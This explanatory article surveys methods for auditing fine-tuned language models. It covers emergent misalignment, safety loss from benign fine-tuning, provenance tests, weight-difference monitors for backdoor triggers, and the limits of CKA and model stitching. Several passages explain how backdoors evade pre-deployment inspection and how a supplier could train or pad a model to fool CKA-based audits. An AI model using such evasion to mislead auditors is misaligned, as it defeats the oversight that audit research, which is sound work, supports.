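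Giving large weights more importance apparently wouldn't fix the comparison. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights across the matrices that hold most super weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and found no measurable effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was unaffected too, even though its largest weights reach 1.20, more than in OLMo-1B. Yu's team had found super weights by looking for spikes in activations, which weight size alone doesn't predict, so these five models may have super weights elsewhere.

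Training the same number of weights can also have different effects depending on where those weights are. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super weights in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this control only once.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't delete weights, and in these experiments LoRA left the super weights almost untouched. But even a very restricted fine-tuning update can have broad effects. A rank-one update adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, 10,000 numbers determine the change to all 25 million weights, and the update can shift the layer's output only along one line.

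Betley and colleagues showed that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice. They saved copies of the model during training, asked each one eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each question, and had another language model judge the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

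The model had begun to answer harmless questions harmfully, but its responses to harmful questions stayed largely the same. StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, therefore showed no strong sign of the change, and an auditor who reran only that benchmark would probably have missed it.

Rao and colleagues are sceptical about how robust emergent misalignment is. In their experiments, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore a misaligned model. Further risky advice did not misalign it again when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, but it did once they equalised the lengths. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which Turner's team had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behaviour. The turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in later phases.

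### Harmless training data can weaken safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, and very little data may be needed. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fully fine-tuning chat models on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples made them comply with many more harmful requests. Harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time in every condition when the 100 examples were those that conflicted least with the model's safety training, so such conflict may not fully explain the effect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training three models that take audio input on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

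Those experiments were designed to find damage, and the models people publish look less alarming. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on five benchmarks of harmful requests. On their combined safety scale, one derivative lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. They report an average loss of 4.9 points, but this includes the original pretrained model, which is the ancestor of the Instruct version. Without it, the seven derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points. Their group of Qwen3-1.7B models showed no average loss of safety.

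*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from other research for why a small amount of training can affect refusals so much. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply, and it may depend on a small share of the weights. Further training may also pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. If the first explanation is right, the update only has to make "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry" at the start of a reply, and the model then tends to go on to answer the request.

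If safety occupied a separate part of the weights, auditors could check whether fine-tuning had changed that part. Some researchers locate it in a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions in which the weights can change. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the SafeTune software, notes that others dispute this because they found that updates for safety and for capability can't be separated linearly. The total distance between two models' weights is an even worse guide to safety, because it counts movement in every direction equally, whether or not that direction affects refusals.

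### Weight differences reveal ancestry

Comparing weights works much better for finding out whether two models share an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, treat this as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The basic test has three steps:

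1. Measure how close the two models' weights are, for example by their distance.
2. Randomly reorder one model's coordinates in a way that preserves its function, measure again, and repeat this 99 times.
3. Count how many of the 99 reordered copies are at least as close to the other model as the original was. If none are, the p-value is 0.01.

This works because the initial weights are random and standard training treats all hidden units alike. If the models are independent, the stored order of the units is one more random order, with a one in a hundred chance of beating all 99 others. If one model descends from the other, the stored order is not random, because each unit sits in the same place as its counterpart.

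A faster version pairs the two models' units in each layer by the cosine between their weights, checks whether the pairing follows the order in which the units are stored, and combines the evidence from all layers. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One pair was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that had 750 billion tokens of further training. As a control, they trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, and the test found no relationship.

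Raw distance does not work as well. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Comparing against the reordered copies solves this, because they show how close two models with those weights would be by chance.

Anyone who reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat this test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for gated feed-forward layers. It pairs the two models' hidden units twice, once using activations from the gate matrix and once using activations from the up matrix. In related models the two pairings agree even after a reordering, because any reordering has to change both matrices in the same way. This test no longer guarantees exact p-values, but it still identified a fine-tuned Llama 2 after they had retrained any one of its feed-forward layers from scratch. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic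 Membership Inference* (2025) presents a later method that doesn't need the other model's weights but does need data from the first model's training.

Shared ancestry is very weak evidence of shared function. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for the next token, and CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. A backdoored fine-tune and a clean fine-tune of the same model would both count as relatives of that model. Conversely, a new model trained from fresh random weights to imitate an old one's outputs counts as independent of it, however well the imitation works.

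### Weight differences can point to new behaviour

For a same-base descendant, one can subtract the old weights from the new ones and study the difference, ΔW. Like any matrix, ΔW splits into a sum of rank-one pieces, called its singular value decomposition. If a is the vector of activations that enters the layer, the change in the layer's output is

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. When the activations line up with v₁, the fine-tuned layer's output has an extra component in the direction u₁.

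These directions often have a recognisable meaning. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), the top directions in an image model fine-tuned on photographs of flowers corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers", while the directions of the full weight matrices had hardly changed.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output directions to monitor a model as it runs. They take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer and record the range of cosines between each direction and the model's activations during normal traffic. The monitor flags any input that produces a cosine outside the range, and widens the range to include it.

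Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on language models with backdoors that switch off refusals, covering nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the replies to prompts that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 66.67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the normal traffic. Other trigger words gave a much better result. False alarms stayed below 1% in all nine combinations. The method did less well on models trained to forget a topic, flagging between 36.21% and 95.42% of replies about the forgotten material, with false alarms of up to 1.79%.

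These results apply to a monitor that sees the trigger when an attacker uses it. An auditor who examines the model beforehand has a harder task. Zhong and Raghunathan interpret a direction by looking at the conversations that score highest and lowest on it. They acknowledge that this can't uncover a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. The directions can also miss what was in the training data. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the fine-tuning data they sampled for OLMo, but none of the directions they labelled was about politics. They suggest that the political content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

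The method also works only if both models use the same coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which translates such directions into words, notes that the result depends on both what the model computes and how its weights are written down. If someone rotates the residual stream after fine-tuning, ΔW mostly describes the rotation.

Even with matching coordinates, the strongest directions don't bound the change in function. Suppose ΔW has two pieces, with strengths 1 and 0.01. If an input produces activations of 1 along v₁ and 1,000 along v₂, the first piece changes the layer's output by 1 and the second changes it by 10. Work on super weights shows that language models do have a few activations far larger than the rest. A monitor that kept only the strongest piece would miss the larger change, and ΔW alone doesn't show which inputs produce such activations.

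## What does similarity of internal activations show?

A change in the weights doesn't show how strongly real inputs will activate the changed parts of a model, but researchers can measure those activations directly. They run the same inputs through two networks, record one layer's activations in each, and calculate how similar the two sets of activations are. The most widely used similarity score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In their tests, CKA consistently identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, and even in networks with different architectures, where other methods failed.

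### How CKA works

Two layers may have different numbers of units in unrelated orders, so comparing them unit by unit makes little sense. CKA instead compares how similarly each layer responds to different inputs. For example, one layer may respond to two photographs of dogs in nearly the same way and to a photograph of a car quite differently, and CKA measures whether the other layer does too.

Let X be a table of the first layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table for the second layer. The calculation has three steps:

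1. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from that column.
2. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of the layer's activations for inputs i and j. Both results have one row and one column per input, however many units the layers have.
3. Treat these two tables of dot products as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.

In symbols, CKA is ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖), where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. With 10,000 inputs, each table of dot products has 100 million entries, but a rearrangement avoids computing them. The sum ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XXᵀYYᵀ. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change its trace, so this equals the trace of XᵀYYᵀX, which is ‖YᵀX‖². The same step shows that ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖. Therefore

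CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't affect it, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all the activations by the same number c multiplies every dot product by c², which leaves the cosine unchanged. So if someone rotates a language model's residual stream, the new model's weights look unrelated to the original's, but the CKA between the two models' residual streams is still 1.

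### Same function with a low score, different functions with a perfect score

Rescaling individual units does change CKA. Take a network with a linear hidden layer of two units, and four inputs for which the hidden activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Multiply the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but the last two activations are now (0, 10) and (0, −10). With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon, the three products are

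XᵀX = (2, 0; 0, 2), YᵀY = (2, 0; 0, 200), YᵀX = (2, 0; 0, 20)

CKA is therefore (4 + 400) / (√8 × √40,004), or about 0.71. ReLU layers and the gated feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen allow the same kind of rescaling, so it can lower CKA there too.

With more units the score can fall much further. Suppose the activations have equal variance in d directions, and one multiplies a single direction by c. Then

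CKA = (c² + d − 1) / (√d · √(c⁴ + d − 1))

As c grows, this approaches 1/√d. With 100 directions, the limit is 0.1, and a factor of 10 already lowers CKA to about 0.20. But *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making networks forget data, proves that mild unequal rescaling keeps CKA close to 1. In the two-unit example, a factor of 1.1 gives a CKA of 0.996.

Networks that compute different functions can get a perfect score even more easily. If two networks share the example's original hidden layer, but one outputs h₁ + h₂ and the other h₁ − h₂, their hidden activations are identical, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet for the activations (0, 1), the outputs are 1 and −1. Similarly, if a developer freezes the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model and fine-tunes the rest, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models is 1 at each frozen layer, whatever the later layers have learned.

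Applying CKA to the outputs doesn't solve this. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that under any measure unaffected by reordering the outputs, two classifiers would count as equivalent even if they assigned 100% probability to different classes. If an update swapped the outputs "safe" and "dangerous", the CKA between the old and new outputs would still be 1.

### Other scores, and how many inputs they need

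Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible. SVCCA does the same after discarding directions with little variance. PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other.

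CCA gives the stretched layer in the example a perfect score, because applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure with this property can give meaningful results when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs. An invertible linear map can turn any set of linearly independent vectors into any other such set of the same size, so the measure rates all these representations as equally similar. A layer with 4,096 units therefore needs more than 4,096 inputs before CCA can distinguish between representations.

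CKA can be misleadingly high when the sample of inputs is small relative to the number of units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the score approaches 1, even for unrelated random activations, as the ratio of units to inputs grows. In a wide layer of random activations, any two inputs produce nearly perpendicular vectors, so the two layers' tables of dot products have nearly the same pattern. For two unrelated layers of p random units and a sample of n inputs, CKA is about p/(p + n). With 4,096 units and 100 inputs, this is 0.98, and lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. Trained layers usually vary in far fewer directions than they have units, which reduces the effect. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this bias and can range from −1 to 1.

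### How well do the scores track behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether these scores respond to changes that affect behaviour and stay stable under changes that don't. They deleted principal components (the directions in which activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of least variance. They used the CKA distance (one minus CKA) between two BERT models trained from different random seeds as a threshold.

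The CKA distance crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on the layer's activations, had fallen from 80% to 63% on a sentiment task where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold at about 85% of components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA distance at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA distance was larger between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

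CKA misses these deletions because it depends on fourth powers. If two representations vary along the same directions, with sizes a₁, a₂, … in one and b₁, b₂, … in the other, then

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ bᵢ⁴)

Suppose a layer has one direction of size 10 and 99 of size 1. The large direction contributes 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers and the other 99 contribute 99 in total, so the CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.995 after all 99 are deleted. If a model's refusals depended on one of those 99 directions, removing it would barely lower CKA.

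Ding and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour across many models. In each test they took the best-performing model as a reference and checked whether models whose representations differed more from its own also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
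|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Questions with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Questions with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

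The test closest to an auditor's situation varied only the fine-tuning seed, across 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT model. The models performed alike on familiar data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Similarity scores computed only on familiar data still partly predicted these differences. The correlations were weak when the pretraining seed varied too, and about 0.05 for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs. Comparing activations on ordinary inputs can therefore give some warning of changed behaviour on unusual ones, but a high similarity score does not rule out such changes.

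Results were also uneven in *ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) that ran 24 measures through six tests. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. One test compared models that differed only in their training seed, and measured how strongly the similarity of their representations correlated with the similarity of their predicted probabilities. In the examples detailed in the main results, CKA's correlation was 0.48 for a BERT model, 0.30 for an image classifier and 0.58 for a graph network.

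In another test, researchers trained groups of models on data containing an artificial clue to the right answer, and the clue's reliability differed between groups. A good measure should find models within a group more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier and the graph network but only 0.38 for BERT. CKA can therefore be informative for one architecture and nearly useless for another on the same question.

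*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity measures often disagree because some are stricter than others. CKA depends on the distances between all pairs of inputs, whereas a nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs lie closest to each other. If one model stretches large distances more than small ones without changing their order, every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall.

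Conclusions from similarity scores also depend on the baseline. Several research groups have asked whether larger language models represent captions more like vision models represent the matching images. For the LLaMA-1 models, Shi and colleagues found a positive trend in CKA with size (0.68), but it turned negative (−0.85) once they calibrated the scores against randomly paired images and captions. They attribute the reversal to using the highest score among all pairs of layers, because the highest score produced by chance also varies between models. When the layers were fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend.

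### Choosing the score in advance

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving part of a dataset, even a single input, far enough in activation space can drastically lower CKA. An input very far from the rest accounts for nearly all the variance, so the table of dot products mostly reflects that input. If n inputs lie equally far from the centre and spread evenly over d directions, and one of them moves further and further away, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches √d/(n − 1). For the four inputs in the earlier example, this limit is 0.47. For 10,000 inputs and 100 directions, it is 0.001, even though only one input has moved.

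Moving a network's activations need not change the function it computes, because the direction of the move can have no effect on the next layer. In a classifier of small photographs, Davari and colleagues moved the last-layer activations of one whole class without crossing the boundaries between classes. The similarity score CKA quickly fell to zero, even though a single linear classifier could still sort both the old and the new activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of only one image also lowered CKA, but they had to move much further.

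Davari and colleagues then trained the network itself to keep its original outputs while producing a chosen CKA value for every pair of layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Its accuracy was 85.5% after training to make CKA as high as possible between all layers, and 85.4% after training to make it as low as possible. They also produced networks whose grids of CKA values looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. All these versions were nearly as accurate as the original, though individual answers may have changed.

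High scores can also arise without manipulation. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a network trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels and an untrained one. Yet the filters in those layers, the small patterns each unit responds to, were very different.

Davari and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, since many applications may never involve such changes. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with downloaded pretrained models. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model from another company is in the same position, and a supplier who knew the audit relied on CKA could train the model to score well.

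### Why representation and function come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain the problem by describing every solution of a simple network. It has a linear hidden layer h = W₁x and an output W₂h, and training minimises the squared error. As with any two linear layers in a row, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the function. The dot product between the hidden activations of two inputs x and x′ then changes from xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′ to

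xᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁x′

If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity, so the dot products and CKA stay the same. Most other choices of Q change both. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ ignores or cancels it. Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four types by what each type minimises besides the training error.

| Type of solution | Also minimises | Dot products in the hidden layer |
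|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activations plus squared output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Sum of all squared weights | Fixed by the training data |

All least-squares solutions compute the same function on every input, yet their hidden activations can form almost any pattern. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions, because changing W₂ alone changes the function without affecting the hidden layer.

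What could make two networks with the same function also have the same representation? Good performance on new data can't, because it depends only on the outputs. Robustness to noise in the inputs can't either, for the same reason. But robustness to noise in the weights can. The smallest possible case has one hidden unit, h = ax, and an output wh, with aw = 1. Suppose the input is 1 and each weight has an independent random error with variance s². The expected squared error of the output is

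s²(a² + w²) + s⁴

The function is the same for a = w = 1 and for a = 10, w = 0.1, but for small s the expected error is about 2s² with the first pair and about 100s² with the second. Among positive weights with aw = 1, the error is smallest when a = w = 1, so choosing the weights most robust to noise fixes the size of the hidden activation.

Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitably scaled noise in both weight matrices, the solutions with the smallest expected error are exactly those with minimum representation norm. Any two such solutions for the same training data have the same dot products between hidden activations, and therefore a CKA of 1 on that data. The converse is false, because swapping two output labels throughout the training data changes the function these solutions compute but not their hidden dot products.

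Real training may push networks towards such solutions, because weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large weights. But a network need not stay at such a solution after training. Rescaling it with a tool such as SmoothQuant changes the sizes of its activations, so an auditor could see CKA fall even though the network's outputs are unchanged.

Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while every predicted label on the training set stayed the same. In linear networks, they tested a decoder, a linear classifier like the probes described earlier, as the weights changed from one solution to another that fit the training data equally well. The decoder soon stopped working. A company that monitors a model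 by reading its activations could have the same problem after an update, even one that leaves every output unchanged.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Apart from reordering units, the symmetries studied in the paper change the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing one of these steps. Each entry in the table of dot products is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, so adding, duplicating or rescaling units can change the table.

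A ReLU network f can be made to resemble an unrelated ReLU network g without changing f's outputs. One way is to copy g's hidden units into f's hidden layer, set their outgoing weights to zero, and multiply their incoming weights and biases by a constant c. If K_f and K_g are the original tables of dot products, the new table is K_f + c²K_g, so the similarity to g approaches 1 as c grows. An auditor might notice the zeros, but one can instead include each copied unit twice, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, so that the two cancel.

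Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores a ReLU network can get grows with its width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function it computes. They measure similarity by the correlation between two tables of dot products. If no input in the sample is a weighted average of the others (negative weights allowed), a wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference. For ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough. High-dimensional inputs such as images nearly always meet this condition when the sample is small.

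Preferring small weights again reduces the freedom. Among the equivalent versions of a network, those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases have no superfluous units, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under a few further conditions, these versions all have the same table of dot products, however wide the network is. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries cover every pair of equivalent networks, and they don't consider changes that span several hidden layers.

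### What full similarity does guarantee

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They use "functional similarity" to mean something other than equal outputs, so their result is consistent with the networks h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, which share a hidden layer but give different outputs.

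Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activations of two layers. Almudévar and Ortega call them representationally similar if neither adds any information about the input to what the other provides:

I(input; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(input; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

They call the layers functionally similar for a task if the same holds with the task's correct answer in place of the input. If the input determines the answer, a layer that adds nothing about the input can't add anything about the answer, so representational similarity implies functional similarity for every such task. The reverse isn't true, because two layers can differ in details that the task doesn't need. For example, one layer might record colour and another discard it, yet both could support a perfect shape classifier.

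This definition concerns what an ideal readout could extract from a layer. Almudévar and Ortega state that the existing readouts need not give the same predictions. In the example, a readout can calculate either h₁ + h₂ or h₁ − h₂ from the shared hidden layer, so a new readout could make either network produce the other's outputs. The networks have the same information available but use it differently. That difference can be decisive in a safety audit, because two models may both represent whether a request is dangerous while only one of them refuses it.

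Conversely, the stretched hidden layer contains exactly the same information as the original but has a CKA of only 0.71 with it. Almudévar and Ortega handle such cases by measuring usable information, the information that a chosen family of calculations can extract. They find the best map in that family from one layer to the other, measure the share of variance it explains, repeat this in the other direction, and take the lower share. For the stretched layer, the share is about 0.60 if the map may only rotate and rescale everything equally, and 1 if it may be any linear map. Whether the two layers count as similar therefore depends on which transformations the next stage can undo.

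In experiments on fully connected image classifiers, CKA closely tracked the version that allows rotation and overall scaling (R² = 0.937). Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 models, using stitching (joining part of one network to part of another) to measure functional similarity. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the proportion of joined networks that kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept more than 95%. All the models were image classifiers and none was a transformer, so whether the pattern holds for language models remains an open question.

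The guarantee also requires full similarity, which a score close to 1 doesn't establish. In the earlier example, deleting 99 of 100 directions left a CKA of 0.995, and no readout can recover what those directions contained. Even a CKA of exactly 1 shows only that the activations match on the sampled inputs after a shift, a rotation and a change of overall scale.

If, on a given set of inputs, two models have identical activations at some layer for every token position, and all their later weights are also the same, then their outputs on those inputs must be the same. An engineer can check this condition directly when an update has changed only the early layers. A CKA of 1 does not guarantee equal outputs, because a rotated copy of the activations would also have a CKA of 1, but the unchanged later layers would generally produce different outputs from it. Even identical activations on every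 sampled input don't rule out a backdoor if none of those inputs contains its trigger.

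## What does it show if half of one network works with half of another?

CKA measures whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way, but it doesn't test whether the rest of a network could use another network's activations. Model stitching tests this by joining the first part of one network to the last part of another. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the first part of one network, the sender, and the last part of the other, the receiver.
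2. Freeze both parts, so that training can't change their weights.
3. Put a small connecting layer between them, usually a linear map plus a constant, and train only that layer. The usual aim is for the joined network to give the right answers on a labelled dataset.
4. Test the joined network on new examples and compare it with the receiver's original network.

Let f₁ be the first part of the sender's network, and let g₁ and g₂ be the first and last parts of the receiver's. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

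penalty = min over s in S of L(g₂ ∘ s ∘ f₁) − L(g₂ ∘ g₁)

Here L is the loss or error rate, S is the set of allowed connecting layers, and ∘ means that each function takes the output of the one to its right. A penalty near zero means f₁ can replace g₁ on this task. A negative penalty means the joined network does better than the receiver's original network.

### What the connecting layer is allowed to do

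S determines which differences the test ignores. If S contains only reorderings, a reordered copy of g₁ has a penalty of zero, but a rotated copy may not. If S contains every linear map, reordering, rotation and rescaling don't affect the penalty. In an earlier example, stretching one of two hidden units by a factor of 10 lowered CKA to 0.71, but a linear connecting layer can undo this by dividing that unit's activation by 10. A linear connecting layer can also discard information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer. This lowers CKA, but a connecting layer can multiply the added coordinates by zero.

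For image networks, the usual connecting layer applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so it can't undo a shuffling of the positions. Such a shuffle doesn't change the CKA score, however.

A connecting layer that is too powerful makes the test meaningless. If S allowed any function, and the sender's activations determined the input, the connecting layer could reconstruct the image and then apply g₁ to it. Every such sender would have a penalty of zero, even one with random weights.

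Bansal and colleagues tested whether stitching can work even when the first network is untrained, by connecting its early layers to the later layers of a trained network. Performance dropped a lot when the cut was in the later layers but only a little when it was in the earliest ones, so success in the first few layers is weak evidence that two networks have learned anything similar. When they retrained all of the second network's layers instead of just a small connecting layer, the test could no longer reliably distinguish a trained first network from an untrained one.

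### The case for stitching

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained networks really differ or only appear to. Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, as the receiver. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks in turn. One had been trained on ImageNet photographs, as AlexNet had, one on photographs of places, and one on both. The table gives the joined networks' error rates on ImageNet, where AlexNet's own error was 43%.

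| Layers taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| All five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained connecting layer, the error was above 99%, so the raw activations were incompatible. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to its task.

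Bansal and colleagues extended the method and argued that it was a better test than CKA. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, using several architectures, including a vision transformer. Stitching a pair at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. When they stitched networks that had learned features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs to a network trained on labels, the error rose by at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while stitching never raised the error by more than 3 points.

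Stitching also seemed to show which of two representations was better, something a symmetric score like CKA can't do. The first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues concluded from results like these that successful networks tend to learn similar representations. That conclusion follows only if networks with very different internals would fail the test.

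### Distant layers that work together

The assumption began to look doubtful when researchers stitched layers that shouldn't match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of layers in the sender into every block in the receiver. A sender layer worked well with almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart the two were. The researchers had expected it to work with only one or two receiver layers at a similar depth. Untrained senders and receivers mostly failed, so the connecting layer wasn't learning the whole task by itself.

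One explanation is that a late layer has already sorted the images into classes, and the connecting layer only has to pass the class on. Hernandez and colleagues also suggested that the connecting layer might "hack" the receiver by producing activations that the receiver never normally gets but that still lead to the right answer. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's usual ones. The distances were typically larger than for a connecting layer trained to imitate the usual activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

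Balogh and Jelasity found much stronger evidence for the second explanation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They compared ordinary stitching, which trains the connecting layer to give correct answers, with direct matching, which trains it to minimize the distance between s(f₁(x)) and the receiver's own activations, g₁(x).

They first ran a simple check. When a network is stitched to itself, each layer should be most similar to itself, and when two networks with the same architecture are stitched together, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. The table shows how often this happened for ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8.3% for the transformers.

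| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stitching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

The failures within a single network are surprising because training started from a perfect answer. Balogh and Jelasity began with the direct-matching solution, which for a layer paired with itself is a map that changes nothing. Training for accuracy then moved the map away from that solution.

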